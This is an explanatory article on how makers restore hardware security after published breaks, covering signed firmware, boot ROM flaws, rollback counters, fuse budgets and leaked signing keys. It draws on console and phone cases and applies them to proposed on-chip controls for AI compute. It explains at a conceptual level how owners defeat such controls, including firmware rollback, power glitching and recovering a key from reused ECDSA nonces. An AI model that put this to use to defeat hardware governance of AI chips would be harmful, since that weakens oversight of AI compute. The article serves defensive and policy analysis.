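# Restoring hardware security after a published break: firmware updates, rollback fuses and revocation

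## Class breaks and what renewal is meant to restore

Hardware security deals with attackers who have physical access to the device and often own it. A satellite TV card decrypts only the channels its holder pays for, a games console runs only games its maker has approved, and most phones start only with the maker's own software. People break restrictions like these fairly regularly, and by the time somebody publishes a method, the maker may have sold millions of devices of the same design.

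*Renewal* means restoring protection on those devices after they are sold, by changing their software or keys or by withdrawing trust from some of them. Renewal matters for AI policy because several proposals for controlling advanced AI would build restrictions into chips. Those restrictions would have to hold for years against a *hostile owner*, someone who has the device, controls its power, network and storage, and wants the restrictions to fail.

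### Breaking one device or all of them

A *class break* is an attack that works on every device of the same design. In *Class Breaks*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2016) explained the idea with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with the next. An electronic hotel lock can have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, anyone can make the card. Teaching slides from COSIC, a security research group at KU Leuven, use the phrase "Break Once Run Everywhere" and give pay-TV cards and games consoles as examples.

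Whether an attack spreads like this depends a lot on what the devices have in common. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*, compared two kinds of smartcard. Pay-TV subscribers' cards often share one secret key, so a pirate who extracts it can make any number of counterfeits. A thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that account. The security firm IOActive (2025) made the same distinction after extracting data from the permanent memory of a cheap microcontroller, the RP2350. The technique adds little risk for products that give each device its own secret, but a good deal for those that store a shared secret in that type of memory.

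A class break is still possible when each chip has its own key, because all chips of one model run the same code and share any flaw in it.

### What happens when a chip starts

Most of the terms used in renewal come from what happens in the first moments after a chip gets power. Caliptra, a security block for data-centre processors, including graphics chips, is a convenient example because its design is public. CHIPS Alliance, the industry consortium that maintains it, describes the design in *Caliptra*.

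The first code to run is the *boot ROM*, which nobody can change after manufacture. It relies on values held in *fuses*, one-time programmable bits that nobody should be able to reset once they are set. According to the CHIPS Alliance's ROM documentation, Caliptra's fuses hold a scrambled 512-bit seed for the device's own secret, a 384-bit fingerprint of the maker's public keys, bits for cancelling those keys, and 128 bits for a security version number.

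The next component is the *firmware*, the changeable low-level software that runs the chip's basic functions. The maker signs each release with a private *signing key*. Under *secure boot*, the boot ROM checks the signature against the public key whose fingerprint is stored in the fuses, and starts the firmware only if the signature is valid.

A signature check alone doesn't stop a chip from accepting old firmware with known holes, because the signature on that firmware stays valid. The Open Compute Project, which writes standards for data-centre hardware, therefore also requires a way to revoke firmware that the maker signed earlier. One method uses the *security version number* (SVN), a number inside the signed firmware that the maker raises only when chips should stop trusting older versions. The chip stores the minimum SVN it will accept in a *rollback counter*, which can only increase,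 and rejects any firmware with a lower SVN.

The boot ROM also computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the firmware before starting it. The chip can later sign a statement of what it is running (an *attestation*) and send it to an outside *verifier*, which decides whether to trust the device.

### The cost per chip

The damage from a break depends on what it costs to use. Let F be the cost of finding the break, N the number of chips an attacker wants to use it on, and m the cost of the work on each chip. The attacker spends F once and m on every chip, so

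cost per chip = F/N + m

If, for illustration, F = $2 million, m = $50 and N = 10,000, finding the break costs $200 a chip, and the work on each chip brings the total to $250. Once somebody publishes the method, everyone else pays $50 a chip, including people who own three chips and could never have justified spending $2 million.

Real attacks can remain expensive to repeat on each device. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an essay about a pocket-sized secure computer on the blog of the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, argues that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment has a good chance of recovering secret keys from virtually any permanent memory. The hard part is finding where the secrets are on the chip. The essay estimates that once the laboratory has studied a design, attacking each further device costs roughly $10,000. Suppose F is $3 million,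 which is probably too high because the laboratory can also use the equipment on other designs. Attacking 10,000 chips would then cost $10,300 each, and publishing the method would reduce that by only $300. Someone using the published method would still need $100 million to attack them all. The attack works on every device of the design, so it fits the definition of a class break, but a high m keeps it from spreading cheaply.

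Official security ratings use nearly the same split. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has laboratories score "identification", the effort to create and demonstrate an attack, separately from "exploitation", the effort to repeat it on another device from a script. Work that takes more than a month scores 5 points in identification and 8 in exploitation, so time that every repeat attacker must spend raises the rating more. If identification exposes a master key common to all the cards, exploitation generally scores nothing. ENISA adds the two scores together and has no counterpart to N. This is reasonable for grading a single card, but it leaves out the advantage of an attacker who has ten thousand cards.

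### What an update changes

If the maker fixes the flaw and every chip gets the fix, the published method stops working and the next attacker has to pay a new F. If the new break also costs $2 million to find and $50 a chip to apply, the price per chip goes back up to $250 for whoever finds it, then falls to $50 again on the day that person publishes.

Pay-TV companies were early to renew their security after breaks. Anderson describes cards that carried several keys or algorithms, only some of them in use. When pirate cards appeared, the operator sent a command over the air that switched legitimate cards to an unused set, and the pirates' customers lost their channels until somebody repeated the attack.

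The second F may be smaller than the first, because attackers keep their tools and what they have learned about the design. ENISA allows for this. When an attacker reuses a new type of attack on other products, the cost of developing it adds points only until a date that the certifiers set. With the invented numbers, if experience lowers the next F to $400,000, renewal raises the price from $50 to only $90.

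Renewal raises m only if the next attack needs more work on each chip. An update might achieve this by closing the last hole that software alone can exploit, leaving only attacks that need each chip on a workbench. If m then rises to $5,000, publishing the attack does little to lower its cost, because the finder pays $5,200 and everyone else pays $5,000.

But most of what makes m high is built into the silicon and can't be added by an update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip, so that an attacker altering the circuitry directly would need to make thousands of high-precision edits to each chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) doubts that the planned size of about 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defences against physical attack. The designer has to choose the block size and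 defences before the chip is manufactured.

All of this assumes that every chip gets the fix. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that a single flawed release could stay exploitable indefinitely on chips whose last update came before it. Such a chip still accepts the flawed release because its rollback counter is lower than that release's version number. If a hostile owner of 10,000 chips never installs the fix, the price therefore stays at $50.

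### The window of exposure

The *window of exposure* is the time from the first use of a break until the vulnerable version can no longer run. Five events mark its course:

1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. The defender learns of it.
3. The maker releases a fix.
4. The owner installs the fix.
5. The device refuses the old version.

The term comes from Schneier (2000), who was writing about ordinary software. In that account, the risk grows when someone announces the flaw, grows much faster when someone releases an automatic attack tool, and shrinks as people install the patch, though some never do. In early 2000, thieves stole credit card numbers through a hole in Microsoft's web server a year and a half after a patch became available. Delays on modern devices can also be long.

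Schneier's window closes on each machine when the patch is installed, which makes sense if the user wants the patch. A hostile owner can install it, pass a check, and then restore the old version. *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer's study of security-critical programs on Android phones, therefore extends the timeline past the point where all devices have the patch, to the point where they reject the old version. Until then, attackers can reinstall a saved copy of the vulnerable program because its signature is still valid.

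Installing a fix and blocking the old version are separate steps in current designs. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, a chip can run firmware with security version 10 while its fuses still permit versions 7 to 9, and whoever deploys the chip decides when to permanently raise the minimum version.

How long the window may safely stay open depends on what the attacker gets. ENISA gives two cases. If a card holds only its own keys and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. An attack on a card that holds keys for the whole system may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

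The worst case for the defender is a break that stays secret, because the defender's response begins at the second event, which a secret break may never reach. Security ratings mostly ignore this case. ENISA assumes that the first attacker shares everything with later ones, though it concedes in a footnote that this is not always so, since rival criminal organisations have little reason to share. Anyone who has spent $2 million on a method for their own 10,000 chips also has little reason to share it, because publishing it would let competitors use it for $50 a chip and prompt the maker to start on a fix. Attestation may not expose such an attacker either, because a chip running the current release will correctly report that release even if it contains a hole the maker has not discovered.

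So publication cuts both ways. It drops everyone else's price to m, and it's also how the defender often finds out.

### Two conditions for renewal

Renewal first requires that some part of the device still be secure. A firmware update depends on the boot ROM to check its signature and on the rollback counter to block the old version. If the break defeats these protections, the attacker can undo the update or forge one.

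DVD players are the standard example of a system with no secure part left from which to restore security. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) explain in *Self-Protecting Digital Content* that the designers of DVD encryption intended new discs to lock out any manufacturer whose keys had leaked. The cryptography was so weak that attackers got around this, and the industry could not repair the system without making every existing player obsolete. The pay-TV cards with spare keys had a related problem once attackers learned to read out a card's memory, where the spare keys were stored.

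Sources disagree about how often the sound part survives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects that restrictions built into AI chips will likely have design flaws that can't be fixed without a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. It cites an expert who said that the security community had broken every hardware security module (a hardened computer that banks use to guard keys) it ever got hold of. But Anderson's group at Cambridge spent years on one such module, the IBM 4758, and never found a way to attack the hardware. They got PINs and keys out through flaws in the software interface, and software can be updated. It's unclear how reassuring this is for AI chips, which have far less physical protection than the 4758 had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the security features on Nvidia's H100 were designed for customers sharing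 a cloud machine and do not protect the processor from physical attack.

The second condition is that the owner must accept the update or lose something by refusing it. Otherwise, according to CHIPS Alliance, someone with physical access can "trivially nullify" any update or recovery feature, wherever the designer puts it. Some early pay-TV customers did this by fitting a device between card and decoder that discarded the operator's cancellation messages, so they kept channels they had stopped paying for.

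Key changes were harder to avoid, because a card that missed one could not decrypt the new broadcasts. Kocher and colleagues wanted to put the same pressure on film viewers, using new discs that carried their own security code and could block playback on a compromised machine until its owner upgraded it. Both schemes work because owners keep wanting new broadcasts or films.

An AI chip seems to need only electricity from outside. It can keep training models with old firmware for as long as the hardware lasts, unless its designer makes it require something more. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that blocks the chip when its firmware is out of date. Petrie proposes an *offline licence*, a signed and limited allowance of computing that the chip needs to keep working. Either would give a hostile owner a reason to update, as long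 as the break has not already disabled the module or the licence check.

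## Signed firmware updates and the flaws they cannot fix

A firmware update replaces one signed file with another, which can fix a flaw in the old file. The device checks the new file's signature with separate code that is usually older and harder to change. If the flaw is in that code, an attacker can still exploit it after the update.

### From the maker's build to the device

The maker compiles the firmware into a file, gives it a version number and computes its cryptographic fingerprint. A signing server then signs the fingerprint. Careful makers keep the signing key in a hardware security module and have several employees approve each release.

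Once a firmware update is signed, it doesn't matter much how it reaches the device, because changing a single bit on the way would invalidate the signature. Consoles and phones download updates, game discs can include them, and data-centre operators send them over a management network.

On the device, the software already running checks the signature and writes the file to flash storage, which in many designs has two slots. The updater fills the idle slot, marks it as the one to try next and restarts the device. The boot ROM then checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If the new version fails to start, the device returns to the other slot, so a power cut halfway through an update doesn't leave it unusable. Once the new version has started properly, the device can raise its rollback counter.

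The signature check before installation mostly protects cooperative users from damaged or fake downloads. A hostile owner can skip it by wiring equipment to the flash chip and writing firmware directly. Defense against such an owner depends on the signature check at startup, which begins in the boot ROM.

### Layers an update can reach

Drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control hardware, are the easiest layer to replace and the easiest for an owner to roll back to an older version. Firmware on the device itself comes next.

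Processors also have *microcode*, internal instructions that determine how they carry out some of their more complicated operations. Intel and AMD distribute corrections to it, but the processor holds these in memory that is erased when the power goes off, so the computer has to load them again at every start. If the owner removes the file containing the corrections, the processor goes back to its factory microcode.

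Flaws in updatable software can be fixed quickly. Hackers announced the first jailbreak of Nintendo's Switch 2 console (a way around its software restrictions) on 22 October 2026, and four days later they were copying games off it. Nintendo closed the hole with firmware 23.5.0 by 10 November, according to Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*. The update did not affect games that people had already copied. A hacker whom Walker quotes also expected that some upcoming cartridges could still be copied, presumably because they had already been made to run on older firmware.

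Sony has had a harder time with the PlayStation 5. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) describes Relapse, a jailbreak from late September that worked on every firmware version except 14.00.00, which Sony had released about two weeks earlier. Most consoles in shops still had vulnerable versions. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) reports that Sony then issued four more security updates between 21 October and 3 December. Shortly before the last one, a hacker whom Sony had paid $50,000 for an earlier bug report told would-be jailbreakers not to update past the 18 November version. This suggests that some firmware newer than 14.00.00 had another exploitable flaw.

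No update can change the boot ROM, the chip's circuits or the secrets that the factory put into the chip. Firmware can sometimes work around a flaw in the circuits by turning off the faulty feature, though this often slows the chip. If a secret has leaked or the boot ROM is flawed, there is usually no feature to turn off.

Some chips have a limited way to patch mistakes in the boot ROM. Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the original Switch, has fuses that hold a few of what Nvidia calls "ipatches". Each patch gives a location in the boot ROM and a short replacement for the instruction there. The factory sets these fuses and then locks them, because anyone who could still write to them could change the boot ROM's behaviour.

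### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo launched the Switch in March 2017. Thirteen months later, hackers published a flaw in its boot ROM.

The Tegra X1 has a recovery mode in which a computer can send it software over USB when normal startup fails. The code for this mode accepted more data than it had set aside memory for, and the excess overwrote memory that determined what the processor did next. This happened before the chip had checked a signature. *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Temkin's original report on the flaw, explained that the flaw compromised everything that depended on the boot ROM, whatever software the device was running, and exposed secrets stored in the fuses.

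A second group, fail0verflow, had found the flaw independently. Its *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* calls every Switch then in existence vulnerable "forever", because Nintendo could correct the boot ROM only during manufacture. The owner had to repeat the attack over USB each time the console started, but that took little more than a cable and a cheap connector, so m in the cost formula was close to zero.

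The patch fuses could not fix consoles already sold. Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable* quotes Temkin as explaining that setting the fuse that marks a chip as a finished product had also blocked access to the fuses for ipatches. Nintendo had shipped more than 14.8 million consoles by then. The same chip was in other products, including Nvidia's Shield and Google's Pixel C tablet.

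Nintendo still tried to restore security with firmware 6.2.0, released in November 2018. The company assumed that the main processor's startup could no longer be trusted and started over on a different processor. This was the TSEC, a small security processor in the Tegra X1 that checks signatures with its own hardware and holds secrets that the main processor can't read. *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret*, by vbe0201, one of the people who studied the TSEC in order to defeat it, describes what followed.

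Before firmware 6.2.0, the TSEC only derived a key at startup and passed it to the main processor, so hackers could run Nintendo's TSEC code unmodified and collect the key. After the update, they still had to run the code unmodified, because any change would have produced different keys. But the new code also took control of the main processor, used secrets unknown to the hackers to decrypt and check Nintendo's startup software, and forced the processor to run that software. Anything the hackers had loaded through the boot ROM flaw then lost control of the machine.

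This was a clever repair, and vbe0201 calls it a mature attempt, but it didn't last. The early versions were fairly vulnerable to attacks that disturb the running hardware, and hackers mostly found ways around the new code. The version in firmware 8.1.0 was harder to avoid, so they attacked it directly. Nintendo's signed code relied on unverified size values and left a secret result in memory when it finished. The hackers used these mistakes to obtain the keys, and eventually they could make the TSEC accept their own code as validly signed.

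Nintendo could have corrected the faulty code, but according to vbe0201 this would have achieved little. The TSEC had no way to revoke a signature, so an attacker could have loaded the old code again and obtained the same keys from it. The second processor gave Nintendo a sound base for rebuilding security for a while, but it lacked the rollback protection needed to recover from its first bug.

Changing the chip did work. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks* reported that Nintendo had begun selling consoles with the boot ROM fix already in their fuses. Some of these reportedly left the factory with system version 4.0.1, which had a software flaw that Nintendo had largely fixed in 5.0.0, but an ordinary update could deal with that flaw.

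In 2019 Nintendo moved to a revised version of the Tegra chip. By 2020 sellers were offering add-on chips that attacked the new model by disturbing its power supply. Buyers had to open the console and solder the add-on in place, so the new hardware at least made the attack harder. Nintendo could still deny online service to the older consoles. Walker notes that owners could exploit the flaw as long as they stayed off Nintendo's online services, and that very few did.

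### Apple's checkm8

In September 2019 a researcher using the name axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which are used in every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). As with the Switch, the mistake was in the USB code of a recovery mode, an attacker needed a cable at every start, and the manufacturer could not fix devices it had already sold. The A12, which Apple introduced in 2018, and later chips resist the attack.

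The consequences were milder because iPhones from the 5s onwards have a second processor, the Secure Enclave, with its own boot ROM. The Enclave combines the owner's passcode with a key that it never gives to the main processor. A thief who used checkm8 on one of these phones could run their own software but would still lack the key to the owner's files.

Apple used this separation again in iOS 14 in 2020, when the Enclave on some affected phones began refusing to unlock user data if the phone had started through recovery mode. Checkra1n, a jailbreak based on checkm8, got around this on the A10 by using a separate flaw in the Enclave. Its developers had no such flaw for the A11, so they told owners of A11 phones to remove their passcodes.

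Apple's second processor, the Enclave, had existed since 2013, whereas Nintendo had to use the TSEC in a role it wasn't designed for, and this must account for some of the difference in results. Apple also had an easier problem. Nintendo was trying to secure its console against the owner, while the Enclave protects the owner's data from other people. An owner who wants to jailbreak the phone can easily give up that protection, but a thief can't.

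### How long other designs held

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went much longer without a boot ROM break. The researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first one about 12 years later, at the RE//verse security conference in 2026. The boot ROM was the one critical piece of code that Microsoft couldn't replace. The conference abstract, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes every other layer as disposable, so that breaking one version of the software gave an attacker no access to the next.

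Microsoft had kept the boot ROM small and reviewed it heavily. It contains about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*. Gaasedelen's attack briefly disturbs the chip's power supply so that the processor executes correct instructions incorrectly, which means it doesn't need a programming mistake like the one in the Switch. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026) quotes Gaasedelen telling the conference that "if we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything."

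The attack is hard to repeat because it needs two disturbances to succeed in the same startup. Each succeeds about 1% of the time, so both succeed in roughly one attempt in 10,000. At one attempt per second, that takes a little under three hours on average. Finding settings that worked at all took millions of trials. KitGuru's *After 12 years the Xbox One has been hacked* notes that the attack applies only to the original 2013 model. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build an add-on chip to automate the process, but considers the practical threat to Microsoft limited because newer consoles have largely replaced this one.

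The delay may bother an owner of AI chips less than it would a console owner. Few people would wait three hours for a console to start, but a company might accept that wait for a processor it restarts every few months, if it could automate the procedure and gain enough from it.

On 31 December 2025, just over five years after the PlayStation 5's launch, someone posted what appeared to be the console's boot ROM keys online, according to Notebookcheck. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys would let people decrypt and study the software that starts the console, but don't amount to a jailbreak. Sony can't change the keys on existing consoles because they are part of the processor. It could put different keys into new chips or replace the circuit boards in a recall, which Tom's Hardware describes as unlikely.

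Reading firmware and replacing it require different keys. A console has to contain a key for decrypting its firmware, so a patient attacker may be able to extract it, but the private signing key can stay with the maker. The leak therefore doesn't let anyone sign PS5 firmware, though it probably makes the next flaw easier to find, which lowers F. Attackers may already have had some of this advantage. The group fail0verflow had claimed in November 2021 to have root keys that decrypted the console's firmware, and Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, took this as more evidence that nobody can make a device hack-proof when hackers have physical possession of it.

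These lifetimes run from about one year for the Switch to 12 for the Xbox One, but they depend on the attackers' interest as well as the quality of the design. Microsoft let Xbox One owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which removed one motive for breaking in. Attackers may also find an easier route. Someone broke a security chip in the PlayStation 2 only in 2026, after four years of work (Leong, 2026, *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*). By then, people had been playing copied games for more than two decades, using add-on chips that got around the console's disc checks.

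### When the signing key gets out

In all these cases the maker kept control of its signing key. If an attacker obtains that key, even a correct signature check can accept the attacker's firmware.

Sony lost such keys on the PlayStation 3 through a mathematical mistake. The console used a standard signature method, ECDSA, in which the signer has to choose a new secret random number for every signature. Call this number k, the private key d and the number computed from a file's fingerprint z. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k, and the second is

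s = (z + r·d) / k

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed public number. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, k and d. Sony used the same k each time. Two signed files therefore have the same r, and subtracting one equation from the other removes d:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

Substituting k into either equation gives the private key, d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r. Everything on the right-hand side comes from files Sony had distributed. Members of fail0verflow presented this attack in December 2010, four years after the console's launch.

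Sony could still respond for a time. According to readers discussing a post by Schneier (2012), when hackers broke one layer of the console's software, Sony issued an update that relied on a lower layer. In October 2012 the keys to the last layer that Sony could update remotely became public. One reader contrasted this with a bug in the signature check of Nintendo's Wii, which Nintendo had been able to correct. Although blog comments are weak evidence for these details, the reasoning holds. An update can correct a faulty check, but it can't make a published key secret again, and if the lowest layer can't switch to another key, it will keep accepting the published one.

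The same readers disagreed about why the PlayStation 3 had lasted four years. Some credited Sony's layered design. Another pointed out that Sony had originally let owners install Linux, and that skilled hackers took a serious interest only after Sony began to withdraw that option.

PC makers have also lost keys without any mathematical attack. Intel's Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for PCs, and each PC maker uses its own keys for it. In 2023 a ransomware group stole 1.5 terabytes of data from the manufacturer MSI, including several private keys, according to slides from the UEFI Forum (2025), the body behind the standard for PC startup firmware. The leaked Boot Guard keys affected more than 100 MSI products, according to slides from the security conference RSAC (2025). Another key from the same theft was found on devices from other companies, including HP and Lenovo. In 2025 researchers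 learned that another manufacturer, Clevo, had apparently left private Boot Guard keys inside a firmware update it distributed. MSI and Clevo can use new keys for new computers, but the old computers have the old key's fingerprint in their fuses and will keep accepting firmware signed with that key.

Nvidia's loss of signing keys in 2022 was less serious for its hardware. The extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the company that February and published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it makes an exception for some old certificates to keep old hardware working. Criminals soon used them to sign malware.

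Those were *driver-signing* keys. Windows checks a driver's signature before letting it into the core of the operating system, so a stolen key helps an attacker get malicious software onto other people's Windows computers. Nvidia's graphics chips check for a signature made with a separate *firmware-signing* key, so the leaked certificates couldn't make them accept altered firmware. Microsoft could respond to the leak by having Windows reject drivers signed with those certificates.

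A hostile owner has very little use for the driver key, because someone who controls the computer can turn off the Windows driver-signature check, or run Linux and load any driver. If a restriction on an AI chip depends on the driver, the owner can therefore defeat it without stealing a key. If the chip's own firmware enforces the restriction, the owner needs either the firmware-signing key or a flaw in the chip. Losing that key would be much worse for the maker than what happened in 2022, unless the chip's designers had included a spare key and a way to cancel the first, as Caliptra's designers have.

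| Where the flaw lies | Example | What can repair devices already sold | What can protect new devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system or other changeable software | Switch 2, 2026 | Update | Update, installed at the factory |
| Hardware logic | A faulty processor feature | Sometimes an update that turns the feature off; otherwise nothing | New chip |
| Boot ROM | Switch, checkm8, Xbox One | Nothing permanent so far | New chip, or a factory patch if the chip has fuses for it |
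| Decryption key in the silicon | PlayStation 5 | Nothing | New chip |
| Driver-signing key | Nvidia, 2022 | New key, and an operating-system update that rejects the old one | The same |
| Firmware-signing key, with a spare on the chip | Caliptra's design | New key | New key |
| Firmware-signing key, with no way to replace it | PCs with leaked Boot Guard keys | Nothing | New key, set at the factory |

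## Rollback counters and fuses

A fix alone doesn't stop anyone from reinstalling the old firmware, because the maker's signature on it never expires. Nintendo's repair of the Switch had this weakness, and hackers could keep loading old code for the second processor.

Old versions are useful to criminals as well as to hostile owners. Android's documentation describes an attacker who controls a phone only until it restarts. The attacker can install an older, more vulnerable version of Android, restart the phone into it and use its flaws to take over permanently, even if the update process is completely secure.

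### The check at startup

Let v be the security version number (SVN) in the firmware and c the number in the device's rollback counter. If the signature is valid, there are three cases:

1. If v < c, the device refuses the firmware.
2. If v = c, the device starts it.
3. If v > c, the device starts it and then raises c to v.

Suppose version 4 has a flaw and the maker releases a fix as version 5. A device with its counter at 4 accepts both. Once the counter reaches 5, the device refuses version 4, even if the owner writes it directly to the flash chip.

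If a device raised the counter immediately and version 5 then crashed, it would reject the working copy of version 4 in its other slot and be unable to start. Under Android's guidance, phone makers should therefore wait until the new version has started successfully. The startup code can, for example, raise the counter at the next restart. Where the owner may choose between two installed versions, the counter should hold the highest number that still lets both start, so with versions 42 and 43 installed it stays at 42.

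The delay also gives a hostile owner time to go back to the old version. If the device waits for the new version to report success, the owner may be able to cut the power each time before it does.

Caliptra, the open security block for data-centre chips, gives the owner less room for this. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's counters rise only during startup, while the chip runs boot ROM code, and only when a signed file requests it. A power cut partway through an increase can't lower the number, and the chip finishes the increase at the next startup. For some components, each release states the minimum version that the chip should enforce from then on. The maker can first ship a fix with the old minimum, see whether it works, and raise the minimum in a second release. A hostile owner who installs the first release can still go back to the flawed version, and only needs to avoid the second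 to keep that option.

### Where to keep the counter

The owner can access a rollback counter stored in the same flash chip as the firmware. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) note in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that attackers can unsolder such chips and copy their contents with ordinary programming tools. An owner could save the chip's entire contents before an update and write them back afterwards, including the old counter. Encrypting or signing the counter wouldn't help, because the saved copy is genuine and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

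Many phones have flash storage with a *replay-protected memory block* (RPMB). The manufacturer gives the processor and the flash chip a shared secret key. According to Busch and colleagues, the two use the key to authenticate their messages, and the flash chip counts writes so that it can reject a recording of an earlier write command. The counter is an ordinary number in this memory and can rise more or less indefinitely.

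However, software that has the key can set the counter to any number, including a lower one. An attacker who takes over the protected part of the processor can therefore probably roll it back.

The device may also have an official way to reset its stored rollback numbers. Many Android phones let the owner "unlock" the device to install other software. Android requires the phone to erase the user's data and set the rollback numbers to zero when the owner unlocks it, and again when the owner locks it. Erasing the data keeps it from a thief, but if the rollback numbers were meant to restrict the owner, the owner could reset them by unlocking the phone.

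Fuses are inside the processor, and software can't clear one after it has burned. In Caliptra, a new owner inherits the previous owner's counter. The drawbacks are that the number of fuses is fixed and mistakes are permanent. If a maker accidentally signs a release that raises the minimum too far, the only remedy CHIPS Alliance offers is another release with a number at least that high.

### Working out a fuse budget

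A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so a chip can't store a rising counter in fuses as an ordinary binary number. Going from 1 (binary 01) to 2 (binary 10) would mean clearing a bit. Instead, chips usually burn one more fuse for each increase and count the burned ones. The counter described on Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter* page uses 255 fuses this way to represent a number that would fit in eight ordinary bits.

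If the chip has B fuses for a counter, uses d copies of each fuse in case one fails, and the maker raises the counter r times a year, the fuses last

B / (d × r) years

Caliptra has several counters:

| What the counter protects | Fuses | Possible increases |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | 128 | 128 |
| The signed list of firmware for the rest of the chip | 128 | 128 |
| The optional list of component versions | 32 | 10, with three copies of each fuse |
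| One component, or several that share a counter | 32 | 10, with three copies of each fuse |

With monthly increases, 128 fuses last more than ten years. A sample configuration from CHIPS Alliance allows only eight increases, which would last two years at one per quarter. Sony released four PlayStation 5 updates in six weeks. At that pace, eight increases would last 12 weeks and 128 would last a little under four years. A design that also burned fuses to record used licences would need separate fuses for that purpose.

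When a rollback counter reaches its maximum, the chip continues to refuse firmware older than the minimum version the counter sets. The maker can still fix new flaws but can no longer make the chip reject the versions that contain them. CHIPS Alliance expects this to be rare, because makers can release ordinary updates without raising the minimum.

Caliptra also has a fuse that turns the rollback check off, intended for development and manufacturing. An owner who found a way to burn it could run older firmware without resetting the rollback counter. The specification forbids the maker from setting this fuse on production chips and recommends that the boot ROM enforce the ban. Chips documented in Qualcomm's *QFPROM fuses* instead have a fuse that turns rollback protection on. Nobody can unset that fuse once it is burned, but a manufacturer that forgets to burn it ships a device without the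 protection.

### What phone makers did with their counters

*Spill the TeA*, the 2024 study of Android phones, found that makers seldom used the counters they had. Busch and colleagues looked at *trusted applications*, small programs that run in a protected part of the processor and handle fingerprints, payments and copy-protected video. The phone stores them as separate signed files and loads them on demand, so each normally needs its own counter.

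The researchers picked 51 recent phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had more than 65% of the Android market. They collected 1,330 firmware images released over several years and extracted 35,541 trusted applications, of which only 293 were distinct because many were successive copies of the same program. They also gathered 37 publicly known vulnerabilities from conference talks, blogs and security bulletins. They matched these to the programs by hand and checked whether the maker had ever raised the counter to block the vulnerable version.

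The researchers found 2,582 cases of rollback exposure, of which 265 remained on the latest firmware images, across 29 of the 51 models. The larger figure counts the same flaw again in each successive firmware image, so the difference doesn't mean that makers had closed nine tenths of the holes. One group of Xiaomi phones, whose trusted applications had no counter, accounted for 584 of the 2,582 cases and 63 of the 265. Across the whole collection, the researchers saw 190 counter increases, but only 22 of the programs involved had a known vulnerable version for the increase to block. Increases that did block one came an average of 99 days after the flaw was published.

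These figures probably understate the problem, because the study could include only publicly disclosed flaws. The researchers also tested real phones. On a fully updated Samsung Galaxy S10, they loaded seven old vulnerable programs, but the phone blocked an eighth because Samsung had raised its counter. They then took control of an outdated program on the S10 and another on a Xiaomi Redmi 9A. The program on the Redmi had never been part of that model's firmware. The researchers had copied it from another phone, and the Redmi accepted its signature.

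Deleting a vulnerable program from later firmware doesn't stop an attacker from using it, because the attacker can put the old file back. On the Pixel 6 and later models, Google stopped loading trusted applications separately and made them part of the signed firmware image, which means giving up support for other companies' programs.

Samsung replied that it had rollback prevention on models released after the Galaxy S22 but couldn't add it to the older phones in the report, because this would take a huge update that included internal infrastructure. The researchers had already seen regular counter increases on the S21 and S22. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and the chipmaker MediaTek had not replied by publication.

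The study also found that raising a counter can give attackers information. Samsung used to raise a program's counter only occasionally, often because of a serious bug, and anyone who compared firmware images could see which program's counter had changed. In one case Samsung raised the counter in February 2019 and published its advisory in May. In another, it raised the counter for a copy-protection program on the Galaxy A10 but not on the S10, A40 or S20, which used the same code. An attacker could learn from the A10 which program to examine, then use the old version on the other three phones.

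Makers can avoid most of this by raising the counters on all affected models together, before they announce the flaw. Raising every counter with every release also hides which increase was a response to a flaw, and Samsung's newer phones come fairly close to doing this. This is practical for counters in flash storage, but a fuse counter can be raised only a limited number of times, and each release would use up one of them.

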